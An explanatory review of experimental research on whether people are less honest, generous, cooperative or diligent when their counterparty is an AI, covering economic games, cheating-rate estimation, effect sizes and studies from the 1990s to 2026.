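# Does knowing that the other party is an AI change how honest and careful people are?

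## The question, and how honesty and effort are measured

Experimental economists and psychologists, and more recently lawmakers, have asked whether people are as honest and careful with an AI system as with another person. The question arises wherever software takes over a role from a person, such as client, caller, bargaining partner, evaluator or supplier. Researchers tell participants, truly or falsely, that they are dealing with a machine, then record what the participants give, say and do when nobody can force them to behave well.

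Suppose a property firm hires a freelance technician to inspect the ventilation in one of its buildings. A manager writes the brief, agrees an hourly rate and asks at the end for an honest account of the hours worked. A month later the technician gets an identically worded brief for another building at the same rate, this time from an AI agent, which is software that the firm allows to find, instruct and pay contractors without a person approving each step. She worked five and a half hours on each job with nobody watching, so she could report seven.

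Arrangements like this exist, though on a small scale. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, reported on RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could offer people paid tasks. Of 779 listings that the MIT researcher Iman YeckehZaare analysed, 72 were labelled as posted by an agent or bot and 676 as posted by a human. Those labels can't be verified from the public data. One man in Budapest earned $70 by standing in a square for two hours with a sign announcing that an AI had hired him, but the client was a human artist. So it helps to distinguish an AI label from a disclosure. An AI label is any information, true or false, telling people that their counterparty (whoever or whatever they are dealing with) is an AI or that a piece of work comes from one. A disclosure is a statement to that effect by the party that deploys the system.

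The label could change more than the hours the technician reports. She might show generosity, giving up something of her own for the counterparty's benefit, by rounding the bill down because the job was easy. Truthful reporting is about whether she reports five and a half hours or seven. Promise-keeping is about whether she comes on Thursday as agreed after getting a better-paid offer for that day. Effort is the care she puts into the inspection, including the unit behind a hatch that no client would know she had skipped. Checking means looking for mistakes in what the counterparty supplies, such as a floor plan that leaves out a plant room. The following sections use "diligence" to mean effort and checking beyond what anyone can enforce.

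There is no reason to expect all five to change together. Someone might pad an AI client's bill and still do a thorough inspection. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, reviewed 162 studies that compared a human partner with an artificial one of matched performance. People were less generous and cooperative toward the artificial partner and showed less moral engagement, which includes moral acts, intentions and feelings of guilt. Their trust in the partner, strategic play in economic games and task performance did not differ significantly.

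### Four ways a label could act

An AI label could change the technician's conduct by at least four routes, and they can pull in opposite directions.

Knowing that the counterparty is an AI may change what she expects it to do, which could affect her honesty even if her moral views stay the same. Padding her hours is risky if she thinks the software will compare them with the building's door log, but safe if she thinks it will approve any plausible number.

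Knowing that the other party is an AI may also make a contractor think less about the principal, meaning the person or firm for whom an agent acts and who gains or loses by the result. Software doesn't need money, so if she pictures it as the payer, she may feel that billing an extra hour and a half costs nobody anything. She would usually be wrong, because there is still a principal behind the software. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) explains that an AI agent has no legal identity, so the contract must belong to its developer, the company that holds the account or the platform. Fortune (2026) described a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna hired two full-time workers, whose formal employer is Andon Labs, the company behind the project.

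Honesty may also depend on the sense of being judged. Economists use the term social image concern for caring what another person thinks of you, even when nothing material depends on it. Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, reasoned that people may lie more comfortably to a machine because nobody is there to think badly of them. The size of any such effect depends on why people tell the truth. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for truth-telling*, concluded from a large body of experiments that the main motives are a wish to be honest and a wish to look honest. An AI label could weaken the wish to look honest, but a contractor who simply does not want to lie has the same reason to bill the correct five and a half hours whether a person or an AI reads the invoice.

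The last route is people's sense that their own contribution matters, and even the direction of this effect is uncertain. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, argue that people may put in less effort once a machine has done the creative part, because further human input seems unnecessary. They also describe the opposite possibility, that people work harder because they see themselves as the indispensable human check on the machine's output.

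The remedy depends on why people behave differently with an AI. A firm can address a technician's expectations by explaining its audits, and her concern for whoever bears the loss by printing its own name on the brief. Neither step gives her a person whose opinion she might care about.

### The games

Most of the evidence on generosity and cooperation comes from economic games, which are small decision problems that people play for real money. *Economic Games* (Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues, 2021) describes them as simplified versions of real situations that keep only the critical features. Each game allows some of the four routes and rules out others.

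In the dictator game, one player receives a sum and decides how much of it to give another, who must accept. Because the giver doesn't have to consider how the recipient will respond, the choice mostly reflects regard for the recipient and concern about how it looks. In the ultimatum game, the recipient can refuse the offer, and then neither player gets anything. A recipient who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. Milinski (2026), in *Economic Games*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, notes that students offer about 40% and usually reject offers below 30%.

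In the trust game, one player can send any part of a sum to a partner. The researcher multiplies the amount sent, often by three, and the partner decides how much to send back. The amount sent measures trust, and the amount returned measures trustworthiness. If the partner can first send a non-binding message ("I will return half"), the game also tests promise-keeping, since researchers can compare the message with what the partner returns.

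In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. The public goods game creates the same conflict between individual and shared interests in a group. Four players start with 10 coins each and may put any number into a pot, which the researcher doubles and divides equally. Each coin contributed returns half a coin to every player, so the contributor loses half a coin while the group gains one.

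The machine penalty is how much less people cooperate or give when researchers attribute the same play to a machine. How to interpret it depends partly on who receives the computer's winnings, which the experimenter must decide because a computer has no use for them. A low offer to the computer hurts another participant if that person collects the winnings, but not if the money goes back to the research budget, and this can differ between experiments with the same rules on screen.

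### Private reports and the cheating rate

The property firm cannot find out how long the technician worked. Researchers recreate this situation with a coin or die that only the participant sees. In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) had people roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. Anyone could claim a better roll without risk of being caught. Unlike working hours, dice and coins have known odds, so researchers can work out how a group of honest people would report.

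Say 1,000 people each toss a coin once, heads wins money, and 600 report heads. About 500 of them should really have tossed heads, which makes about 100 reports false. Only the 500 or so who tossed tails had anything to lie about, and 100 out of 500 is 20%. In general:

cheating rate = (reported share − true share) / (1 − true share)

For the coin, this is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20, or 20%. The division makes tasks with different odds comparable. If only a six wins on a die, the true share of wins is one in six. A reported share of one in three again gives 20%, although the raw excess is about 17 percentage points, compared with 10 for the coin.

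The 20% is easy to misread as the share of participants who lied, which was about 10% in the coin example (100 of 1,000 people). Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, derive the same formula in a different way. They assume that some share of people will claim a win whatever the coin shows, while everyone else reports truthfully. If 200 of the 1,000 would always claim a win, about 100 of them toss heads and don't need to lie. On that assumption, 20% is the share of people prepared to lie, which is larger than the share who did.

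A single reported win doesn't prove that someone lied about a coin toss, because they may have won. An honest person has about one chance in a thousand of winning ten tosses in a row, so ten claimed wins in a row are strong evidence of lying, though not proof. In the repeated coin tasks that Abeler and colleagues collected, fewer than one participant in 20 always reported the winning side.

The formula also assumes that nobody reports a loss after a win. That seems safe. Garbarino, Slonim and Villeval (2018), in *A Method to Estimate Mean Lying Rates and Their Full Distribution*, cite an experiment with a die that secretly transmitted each roll, in which participants understated their result in 9 of 2,880 cases. Chance is a bigger problem, because a group of 100 will often toss 45 or 55 heads instead of 50. Garbarino and colleagues calculate that if 60 people in 100 report heads, the 95%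 interval for the share of losers who lied runs from about 4% to 34%. For 600 in 1,000, the same reasoning gives roughly 15% to 25%. It would therefore be hard to distinguish a cheating rate of 10% from one of 20% in an experiment with 100 people reporting to a person and 100 reporting to an AI, and a finding of "no difference" from groups of that size is weak evidence that the cheating rates are the same.

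There is some evidence that a coin-toss task with small prizes predicts dishonesty outside the lab. Maréchal and colleagues list studies in which the task predicted violations of prison rules, absence from work, fare-dodging and the watering-down of milk. The size of the prize seems to matter little. Across 429 experimental conditions with more than 44,000 people, Abeler and colleagues found that participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and that this held for prizes from a few cents up to $50. Comparisons between different kinds of task are less reliable. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objected to a 2019 meta-analysis of 558 dishonesty studies, arguing that results from different tasks cannot be meaningfully compared or combined. Comparing a human and an AI counterparty within one task avoids that problem.

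### Measuring effort

*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes the simplest form of an old problem in economics. When one party does the work and another benefits, the party doing the work has reason to cut corners if the other cannot see the effort. To measure effort, experimenters need tasks that let them observe it even when a client could not.

Time spent is easy to record but hard to interpret, since a slow participant may be careful or distracted. Output, such as the number of words a person types from a text in one minute, is a firmer measure, but it mixes effort with skill, so researchers rely on random assignment to even out skill between groups. Optional tasks come closer to measuring diligence. Nikolova and colleagues had participants rate campaign slogans, then invited them to write one of their own and counted who did. To measure checking, researchers can plant a known number of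 errors in a document and count how many each person finds. A fair score also counts false alarms, because someone who flags every line will catch every error.

Studies measure outcomes in different units, such as minutes, words and defects, so reviewers often convert differences into Hedges' g. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups (the usual spread between individuals), with a small downward correction for small samples. If people spend an average of 20 minutes checking a report for a human client and 18 for an AI client, and the standard deviation is 5 minutes, the result is 2/5, or 0.4. With 20 people in each group, the correction reduces it to 0.39. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these labels do not indicate practical importance. The same two-minute difference would give about 0.2 if the standard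 deviation were 10 minutes, and a small g on a safety check that people repeat every day may matter more than a large one in a single game.

### Three designs

Nearly all the experiments assign people at random to a human or an AI condition. They differ in what the AI condition contains.

Some researchers keep the work, or the moves in a game, the same and change only the label that tells people whether a human or an AI is responsible. Nikolova and colleagues showed everyone the same three slogans, but half the participants read that a marketing professional had written them and the rest read that AI software had. Any difference between the groups beyond chance must then come from the label. But the participants never dealt with an AI, as Nikolova and colleagues acknowledge, and the method works only to the extent that people believe the label.

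Other studies compare a real AI system with a real person. This is closer to what the property firm would deploy, but the two differ in many ways at once. The software may answer faster, phrase its requests differently and make stranger mistakes, and any of these could affect how people treat it. Careful scripting reduces these differences. For example, Maréchal and colleagues had people report coin tosses in identical words to a live experimenter or to an automated voice line.

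The cheapest method is to describe a situation and ask people what they would do or feel. Scenarios can cover behaviour that no ethics board would allow in an experiment, such as making a false insurance claim, but no money changes hands and respondents face no consequences for their answers. Scenario studies tend to get the direction of an effect right but may exaggerate its size. When Maréchal and colleagues paid survey respondents to predict the results of the coin-toss experiment, the respondents expected a gap between person and machine more than twice as large as the real one. Nikolova and colleagues likewise note that scenario studies of meaningful work report stronger reactions to AI than their own experiment did, though the effect sizes are not directly comparable. Zhou and colleagues pooled live and imagined interactions, so some of this uncertainty applies to their averages. They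 describe the drop in generous and cooperative behaviour as medium to large and the drop in moral engagement as small to medium.

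## Computer opponents as a laboratory control, 1990s and 2000s

Economists used programs in place of people long before anyone asked how people would treat AI. Most of them wanted to hold one side of a game constant so that they could study the person on the other side. In *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, March (2019) reviewed 90 of these experiments, a few of them from the 1960s and 1970s. In a typical case, sellers in a laboratory market post prices, which buyers accept or refuse. Human buyers sometimes refuse a price that would still earn them a profit, and this limits what sellers can charge. Researchers who wanted to study only the sellers used programmed buyers, which bought at any price below a set value.

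In the 1990s and early 2000s researchers also began replacing human partners with computer programs to measure motives. Suppose a player gives half her money to a stranger. She may want the stranger to have it, hope for something in return, dislike looking greedy, or have misread the rules. If she learns that the stranger is a program with a preset plan and no use for money, she has nobody to be kind to and no favour to hope for, but she can still misread the rules. On this logic, the drop in her giving measures her regard for other people, while any remaining giving reflects confusion or a calculation she would make against anyone. The comparison works only if swapping in a program changes nothing else about her situation, which is hard to arrange.

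### Unfair offers

The ultimatum game suited this method because a responder who refuses a low offer gives up money, and she could have either of two motives. She may dislike ending up with less than the other player, however it came about, or she may want to punish someone for treating her badly. To separate these motives, Blount (1995), in *When social outcomes aren't fair*, had a computer generate some of the offers at random. Responders accepted unequal offers more often from the computer than from another participant, so refusals are at least partly a reaction to the person making the offer. But a random draw gives everyone the same chance of the larger share, so people can regard an unequal result as fair. A low offer from an AI agent that bargains for a firm is different because it serves the firm's interest.

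In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (2003), Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues used a computer as a bargaining partner. They scanned the brains of 19 people as they responded to offers to split $10 in each round. Participants first met ten people and were told that these would be their partners. In ten rounds the screen showed the name and photograph of one of these people, and in another ten it showed a picture of a computer. The offers were the same in both sets of rounds: five even splits, one offer of $3, two of $2 and two of $1.

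Participants accepted every even split. They refused about half of the $2 offers and about 60% of the $1 offers when the offers seemed to come from people, but significantly fewer when they came from the computer. Low offers from people also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a brain region that other studies link to pain, anger and disgust. Participants with a stronger response there refused low offers more often. Sanfey and colleagues concluded that people react more emotionally to unfairness from a person than from a computer.

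That may be right, but the refusals have a simpler explanation. Turning down $2 from a person takes $8 away from someone who behaved badly, while turning it down from a computer gives up the same $2 and punishes nobody. The experiment can't show whether people would be as lenient if a firm would collect the computer's $8. It was also small, with 38 decisions for each of the two lowest offers under each label.

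The researchers had scripted the "human" offers too. Experimental economists generally forbid such deception, but Sanfey and colleagues defended it by noting that no participant voiced suspicion afterwards and that refusal rates matched those in studies without deception. The deception is useful for studying the effect of a label, because the "human" and computer offers differed only in the label and what people inferred from it.

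### Kindness or confusion

Behavior in the public goods game was harder to explain. Players contribute even though they get back less than one coin for each coin they give, and their contributions usually shrink over the rounds. One explanation is that players start out kind but become discouraged when others give less. Another is that they misunderstand the game at first and gradually learn how it works.

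In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) had 52 University of Arizona students play ten rounds of a game in groups of four. In each round a player had 50 tokens. A token was worth one cent to a player who kept it, and half a cent to each member of the group if she put it into a group account. Twenty students played with people in the same room. The other 32 each played with three "robots" and were told in the instructions that their choices would not affect how the robots played. Before each choice, the screen showed how much the robots were about to contribute. Houser and Kurzban set the robots' combined contribution at three times the average human contribution in the same round, which came to 93 tokens in the first round.

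A student in the robot condition who understood all this had no reason to contribute. She lost half a cent on each token she put in the group account, and no other participant gained anything. Students playing with robots contributed 28.6% of their tokens, against 52.8% for students playing with people. Since 28.6 is 54% of 52.8, Houser and Kurzban attributed about half of the cooperation in the ordinary game to confusion. Answers to their questionnaires also suggested confusion. One student reported having earned more by investing in the group account, which the rules made impossible.

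Houser and Kurzban's conclusion about the decline over time is less well supported. Contributions to robot groups fell from 46% in the first round to 14% in the last, while contributions to human groups fell from 62% to 51%. Houser and Kurzban argued that people learning the rules could explain the whole decline. This assumes that students were equally confused in both conditions. If they were, the gap between the conditions should measure kindness, which would mean that kindness grew from 16 percentage points to 37. It seems more likely that students worked out the robot game faster. Houser and Kurzban thought that announcing the robots' contributions might have made the incentives clearer.

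Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008), in a comment with the same title, studied the decline in contributions by withholding the information players would need to understand the game. Learning in this confused state accounted for 41% of the change in contributions in the ordinary game. They treat this share as a lower bound.

Houser and Kurzban listed other reasons why someone might give to a robot group. A student might want to leave more money in the research budget, or avoid looking greedy to the experimenters, who knew which students were playing with robots. She might also not believe the instructions. Houser and Kurzban ran the three robot sessions after the others, so students were not randomly assigned to play with robots.

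A later experiment supports the idea that much apparent kindness in public goods games is not kindness. Many players match what others give, and economists often take this for fairness. Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found that players divide into the same types, such as matchers and non-contributors, when their groupmates are computers. Players don't owe fairness to a preset program, so matching alone is poor evidence of fairness between people. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* acknowledges an objection to all this work, that a game with computerised groupmates is arguably a different game.

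The 24-point gap between Houser and Kurzban's conditions does not isolate the effect of an AI label, because when the partners became machines, it also became impossible for any other participant to gain from a contribution.

### Politeness and promises to computers

Economists used computer opponents to take the other person out of an experiment, but Reeves and the communication researcher Clifford Nass (1996) argued in *The Media Equation* that people respond to computers and television much as they respond to one another. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, called the approach "computers are social actors". Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, argued that people apply social rules to computers out of habit, without asking whether the rules fit a machine. If that is correct, the economists' control condition did not remove social behaviour, and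 some of what students gave to Houser and Kurzban's robots may have been habitual kindness.

In *Are people polite to computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) had 30 people do a task with a text-based computer and then asked them how well it had performed. Some answered on that computer, some on paper and some on a different but identical computer. Those who answered on the same computer rated it higher than the others did, and their ratings varied less. A second study with 30 people and a talking computer gave the same result.

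Being polite when rating a computer is a small failure of candour, like praising a dull dinner to the host. It suggests that concern for social image, or a similar habit, can affect people's answers even when no person is asking the question. But nobody in these studies rated a human partner, so they can't show that people are as polite to a computer as to a person. Research on reciprocity similarly compared how people treated a computer that had helped them with how they treated another computer. The politeness studies measured ratings, not whether people would lie to a computer for money or share money with it.

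Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, objected to the method of taking an established finding about people, replacing one person with a computer and rerunning the experiment. When they varied whether participants believed their partner was a person or a computer, participants behaved differently. The two research traditions can be reconciled, because people can be more polite to a computer than to a sheet of paper and still treat it less well than they treat a person.

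In *A Prisoner's Dilemma Experiment on Cooperation With People and Human-Like Computers*, Kiesler, Sproull and Waters (1996) measured how often people kept promises to a human or computer partner. The human partner worked for the researchers. Participants could discuss the game with their partner before choosing whether to cooperate, and most proposed to cooperate after the first discussion. They kept their promises to a text-only computer as often as to a person, but less often to a computer with more human-like features. Overall, they broke promises to computers more often than to people. Cooperation fell sharply when either kind of partner avoided discussion.

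Discussion mattered a great deal even with a 1990s computer, and making the computer more human-like did not help. *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023) reports a result similar to the one for text-only computers. In its prisoner's dilemma, about 60% to 80% of participants committed to cooperate and did so when their partner, whether human or AI, had proposed cooperation and kept its word.

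### Selfish, rational and exploitative play

Of the 90 experiments in March's review, 54 compared play with programs to play without them. March found that people generally act more selfishly and more rationally with programs, where "rationally" means closer to how economic theory predicts someone who wants to earn the most would act. In public goods games, contributions were around 50% lower, in line with Houser and Kurzban's result.

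In a public goods game, selfish and rational play are the same, since giving nothing earns the most. They can be told apart where generosity is not at stake. March describes a laboratory asset market in which traders knew what the asset was worth and still bid its price far too high. When a single person traded with programs that they knew would follow the theory, mispricing fell by half. The trader's expectations had changed, because there was no longer any need to guess what other people would do, but the trader had not become less generous.

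Expectations can also make people more cooperative. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that March cites, participants had a 50% chance of meeting a program that played tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move. They cooperated more than participants who could meet only people. Treating a program well can be in a person's own interest if it reliably returns good behaviour. In another of the experiments, people who had bargained with programs played closer to the prediction for self-interested players, and they kept doing so when researchers then matched them with other people.

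March also found that people often learn to exploit programs. Shachat and Swarthout (2008), in *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*, describe an early case in which a program chose one of two moves 60% of the time for 200 rounds. The participants were not told this, but they gradually came to choose the best reply about three-quarters of the time. According to March, people can also exploit programs that adapt to them, even with little information about how the programs work. However, participants in one simulated industry could beat several simple learning programs but not a program that merely imitated, and some trading programs earned more than the people they traded with. Exploiting a program in this way is not dishonest, because using a pattern in an opponent's play is within the rules, and people do it to each other.

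Games of pure conflict are a useful comparison because they leave no room for kindness, which a machine opponent might otherwise reduce. Shachat and Swarthout used one game in which one player's gain was always the other's loss, and another that was not of this kind. Two people played each other for 23 rounds, and then each unknowingly played a program that updated its choices with a learning formula. Shachat and Swarthout concluded that in most situations people's choices did not differ significantly with the type of opponent. But in the game of pure conflict, while people in one role played the same way against programs as others had against people, people in the other role played quite differently against both of the programs tested.

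Nobody told the participants about the switch, so the experiment measures how people respond to a program's moves, not how they respond to knowing that the opponent is a program. An experiment by Levitt and colleagues (2010) is a closer test because its participants did know. March reports that replacing human opponents with programs made little difference there, again in games of strict competition.

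### What these programs left out

These older results come from experiments with simple programs. About half of the experiments March reviewed used a program that played the theoretically correct strategy. Most of the others used programs that followed a fixed rule, adjusted their play by a formula, or replayed choices that people had made in earlier sessions. The researchers usually told participants how the program would play, often in detail. That is good experimental control, but someone who deals with an AI system at work has to guess how it will behave.

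Usually nobody received the computer player's earnings. Economists wanted this because people cannot be generous to, or envy, a partner that gains nothing. March points out that this ignores the experimenter, who keeps the money, and that concern for whoever deploys a program may matter more as people use such programs to act for them. In one of the few experiments to vary who received the earnings, Yamakawa and Okano (2016) found that contributions to a public good rose when some participants received a computer player's earnings. Later researchers have tested the point directly.

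## Generosity and exploitation in games with algorithms, 2010 to 2026

Economists had measured kindness between people by how much more people gave to each other than to computer programs. In the 2010s psychologists and computer scientists became interested in this gap, the machine penalty, itself. They expected software to share roads with people, bargain with them and work beside them, and they wanted to know why people treat it worse and whether anything could change that.

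### Guilt and opportunity

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016), in *People Do Not Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*, studied guilt and envy, two emotions that affect how people divide money. Someone who has taken too much may feel guilty and give some back, while someone who has received too little may feel envy and try to reduce the other player's payoff. In public goods, ultimatum and dictator games, participants felt as much envy toward machines as toward people, but considerably less guilt.

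Besides guilt, the machine penalty may also reflect caution, with a player cooperating less with an AI because she expects it to be selfish and wants to protect herself. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) set out to distinguish this caution from exploitation, where a player expects the AI to cooperate and takes advantage of it.

In their version of the trust game, the first player can end the game, which leaves both players with 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for herself with nothing for the first player. A point was worth two cents, so a second player who took everything instead of sharing equally gained 60 cents and cost the first player $1.40. The 403 participants, all recruited in the United States, played once, either with a person or with a partner they knew was an AI. The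 researchers set the AI to cooperate as often as people in the same role had.

First players trusted the AI about as often as they trusted a person (78% and 74%). Among second players, 75% chose the equal split when a person had trusted them, but only 34% did when an AI had. Caution can't explain this gap, because second players already knew that their partner had cooperated. They had also expected similar levels of trust from both kinds of partner, with 79% predicting that a human would trust them and 83% predicting that an AI would.

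The gaps were smaller when both players chose at the same time. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, 49% cooperated with a person and 36% with an AI. In Chicken, a game in which both players do worst if neither gives way, the figures were 69% and 56%. These two results are less certain than the trust game result. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only lower cooperation with the AI, and both gaps would narrowly miss the usual 5% significance threshold in two-sided tests.

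Karpus and colleagues used a game called Stag Hunt to test whether people simply enjoy beating machines. Two players who cooperate earn 100 points each. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 50 and the cooperator gets nothing, so the defector beats the other player but earns less than by cooperating. Cooperation was 86% with people and 80% with AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants took advantage of the AI when doing so earned them more, and mostly did not when it earned them less.

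### Japan and the United States

Nearly all the earlier evidence came from Western countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) ran the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with the American data. In the trust game, second players in Japan chose the equal split 56% of the time with an AI and 66% with a person. In the prisoner's dilemma, players cooperated 42% of the time with an AI and 41% with a person.

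The researchers also asked participants to rate their feelings about the outcome from 0 to 6. Among those who had taken advantage of a cooperative AI, average guilt was 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans who had taken advantage of a person averaged 1.5. These averages leave out people who cooperated because they expected to feel guilty, so they probably understate how much guilt matters.

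Karpus and colleagues conclude that exploitation of AI is absent in Japan, which goes further than their data. Across the two games in Japan, among participants who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 61% cooperated with an AI and 69% with a person. The researchers calculated that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap of that size. A safer conclusion is that, in the trust game, the gap between cooperation with people and with AI was smaller in Japan than in the United States. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference between the countries was not statistically reliable.

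It isn't clear why the countries differ. Karpus and colleagues mention a survey in which Japanese respondents were more likely than Americans to think that robots can have emotions. They also suggest that people in Japan may worry more about their reputation, even with a machine, or may more readily imagine a person who gains or loses depending on the machine's result.

### Who gets the machine's money

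In the experiments in both countries, the AI's points went to nobody, so an American who kept all 100 points took nothing from another participant. It may even seem surprising that a third of second players gave up 60 cents for a program. This situation is unusual outside the laboratory because, as Karpus and colleagues point out, people are unlikely to build artificial agents that never benefit any human. A driver who cuts in front of an automated taxi, for example, delays its passenger.

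Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2025), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed the instructions of earlier experiments and found that researchers had differed widely in how they handled the machine's earnings and in what they told participants about them. They then tested how much this matters in an experiment. Some participants knew that a human would receive the machine's earnings, some knew that no human would, and the rest had no information about it. Participants who knew a human would benefit cared substantially more about the machine's earnings, and returned its favours more, than those who knew no human would.

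Participants who weren't told who received the machine's earnings are the most relevant to everyday life, since people dealing with an automated caller or client are rarely told who profits from the conversation. These participants showed little concern for how much the machine earned. From a follow-up survey, von Schenk and colleagues concluded that people form self-serving beliefs about who gets the money. People tend to assume that nobody does when that makes it more comfortable to take advantage of the machine.

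For the technician whose client is an AI agent, this evidence supports naming the property firm on the brief, or better still the person whose budget covers the work. How much that would help is uncertain. The beneficiary in such experiments is usually another participant in much the same position as the person deciding, and people may feel less for a company. The experiments also measured generosity and reciprocity, not honest billing.

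### The pooled results

Zhou and colleagues could pool 146 of the 162 studies in their review. They calculated separate averages for 23 kinds of response, and the table gives five of them. A negative g means people showed less of the behaviour toward an artificial agent than toward a person.

| Behaviour | Hedges' g | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing in a dictator game | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
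| Moral engagement, such as moral acts and feelings of guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Behavioural trust, such as relying on the partner under uncertainty | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Strategic economic behaviour | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |
| Objective task performance, such as accuracy or speed | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 | 23 |

A g of −0.65 means that about three-quarters of the people paired with an agent give less than the average person paired with a human, assuming prosocial behaviour follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. On the same scale, the gap was about 1.0 among second players in the American trust game and about 0.3 in the American prisoner's dilemma.

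Giving can fall this far while trust stays the same because people can trust a partner for entirely selfish reasons. The first players in the American trust game had good reason to cooperate with anyone likely to return the favour, and they were as willing to trust an AI as a person. Only the second players could gain at their partner's expense. Zhou and colleagues describe this pattern as people giving artificial agents the same instrumental value as humans but less intrinsic value. The same reasoning applies to task performance. Someone who wants to do well has as much reason to work accurately with a capable program as with a capable colleague, although accuracy on a set task is different from diligence.

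The small average for strategic economic behaviour is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues use this category for games in which players have to anticipate each other, and they note that fairness and reciprocity can affect those choices along with self-interest. Because the average combines choices made for these different motives, it could easily be small even if people were really less generous.

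The two large effects, on prosocial behaviour and moral engagement, rest on the fewest studies. Zhou and colleagues tested for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results, only where they had at least ten studies, which excluded both of these effects. They also searched only peer-reviewed work, so if some researchers found no gap in giving and never published, the average of −0.65 overstates the gap. The estimates for trust and performance rest on more studies and have fairly narrow intervals, which makes a large average difference unlikely, though the results of individual trust studies varied a good deal.

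The pooled studies appeared between 2003 and 2024, and none used generative AI. Most involved a single encounter with a program that followed rules, used older machine-learning methods or had a hidden human operator. The averages therefore describe how machines were treated before people could talk with a language model.

### Experience with a good partner

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) studied a case in which a machine penalty hurts both sides. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot, and the researchers told them, truly or falsely, which it was. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, note that this design separates the effect of how the bot plays from the effect of what people think it is. The bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when participants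 knew they were playing a bot. Participants did not get over their bias during the game, even though the bots kept cooperating.

American second players who exploited an AI earned more money by doing so. Participants who hold back from a reliable bot in a repeated game give up their own gains from cooperation, yet those in the 2019 experiment did not start cooperating more as they gained experience.

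It did happen when people could compare human and AI partners directly. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 975 people. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, by the same team, gives the design and figures for two experiments. In each round, a player called the selector could keep 10 points or entrust them to one of two candidates. The researchers tripled the entrusted points, and the chosen candidate returned as many as they had decided to. Before choosing, the selector could send each candidate a question and read the replies. Half of the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, with instructions that explained the rules but suggested no strategy.

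The bots returned about 19 of the 30 points on average, while human candidates returned 11 or 12. When nothing on the screen identified the bots, selectors picked people and bots about equally often. The bots' messages were more than twice as long, but selectors did not use this difference to tell them apart. In the first experiment, selectors' expectations of human candidates were accurate at first but about 4 points too high by the end, apparently because they attributed the bots' generosity to people.

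When an icon showed which candidates were bots, selectors who invested chose the human 59% of the time in the first two rounds but only 42% of the time in the last five of the ten rounds. By the final round, they expected about 18 points back from a bot and 13 from a person. They still slightly underestimated the bots, but they lost less from poor choices than selectors who saw no icons. The exact size of the reversal is uncertain because each condition had only 15 independent groups, and the 59% and 42% are both barely significantly different from an even split.

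The icon let people link their experience to the right kind of partner, as an AI label should. But selectors were deciding whom to trust with their own money, and they earned more by choosing the bots. Unlike the second players in the American trust game, nobody in these experiments had a chance to be generous to a bot that had trusted them. Competing with bots did not make human candidates more generous either. They returned about as much in mixed groups as in groups without bots, and labelling the bots made little difference to how much they returned.

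### One machine in a group of people

Most of these games involve two players, but in workplaces AI systems often join teams. In Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut's *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), groups of three people and one programmed player played ten rounds of a public goods game. Each player had 100 tokens per round, and the researchers multiplied the group's contributions by 1.5 and divided the result equally. Half of the groups believed the programmed player was an AI, and the other half believed it was a person. It always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average. After each round, participants saw the group's total and their own earnings, but not individual contributions.

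The 236 participants typically contributed 40 to 50 tokens at first and 30 to 40 later, whichever label they saw. The estimated difference between the labels was 0.4 tokens, with a 90% interval from about 4 tokens lower with the AI label to 3 tokens higher. Mutzner and colleagues also tested for equivalence and found that any difference was smaller than 5 tokens. This is stronger evidence that the label made little difference than an ordinary finding of "no significant difference", although they did not preregister the 5-token limit. About 19% of participants said they had doubted the description of their group, but excluding them did not change the conclusion.

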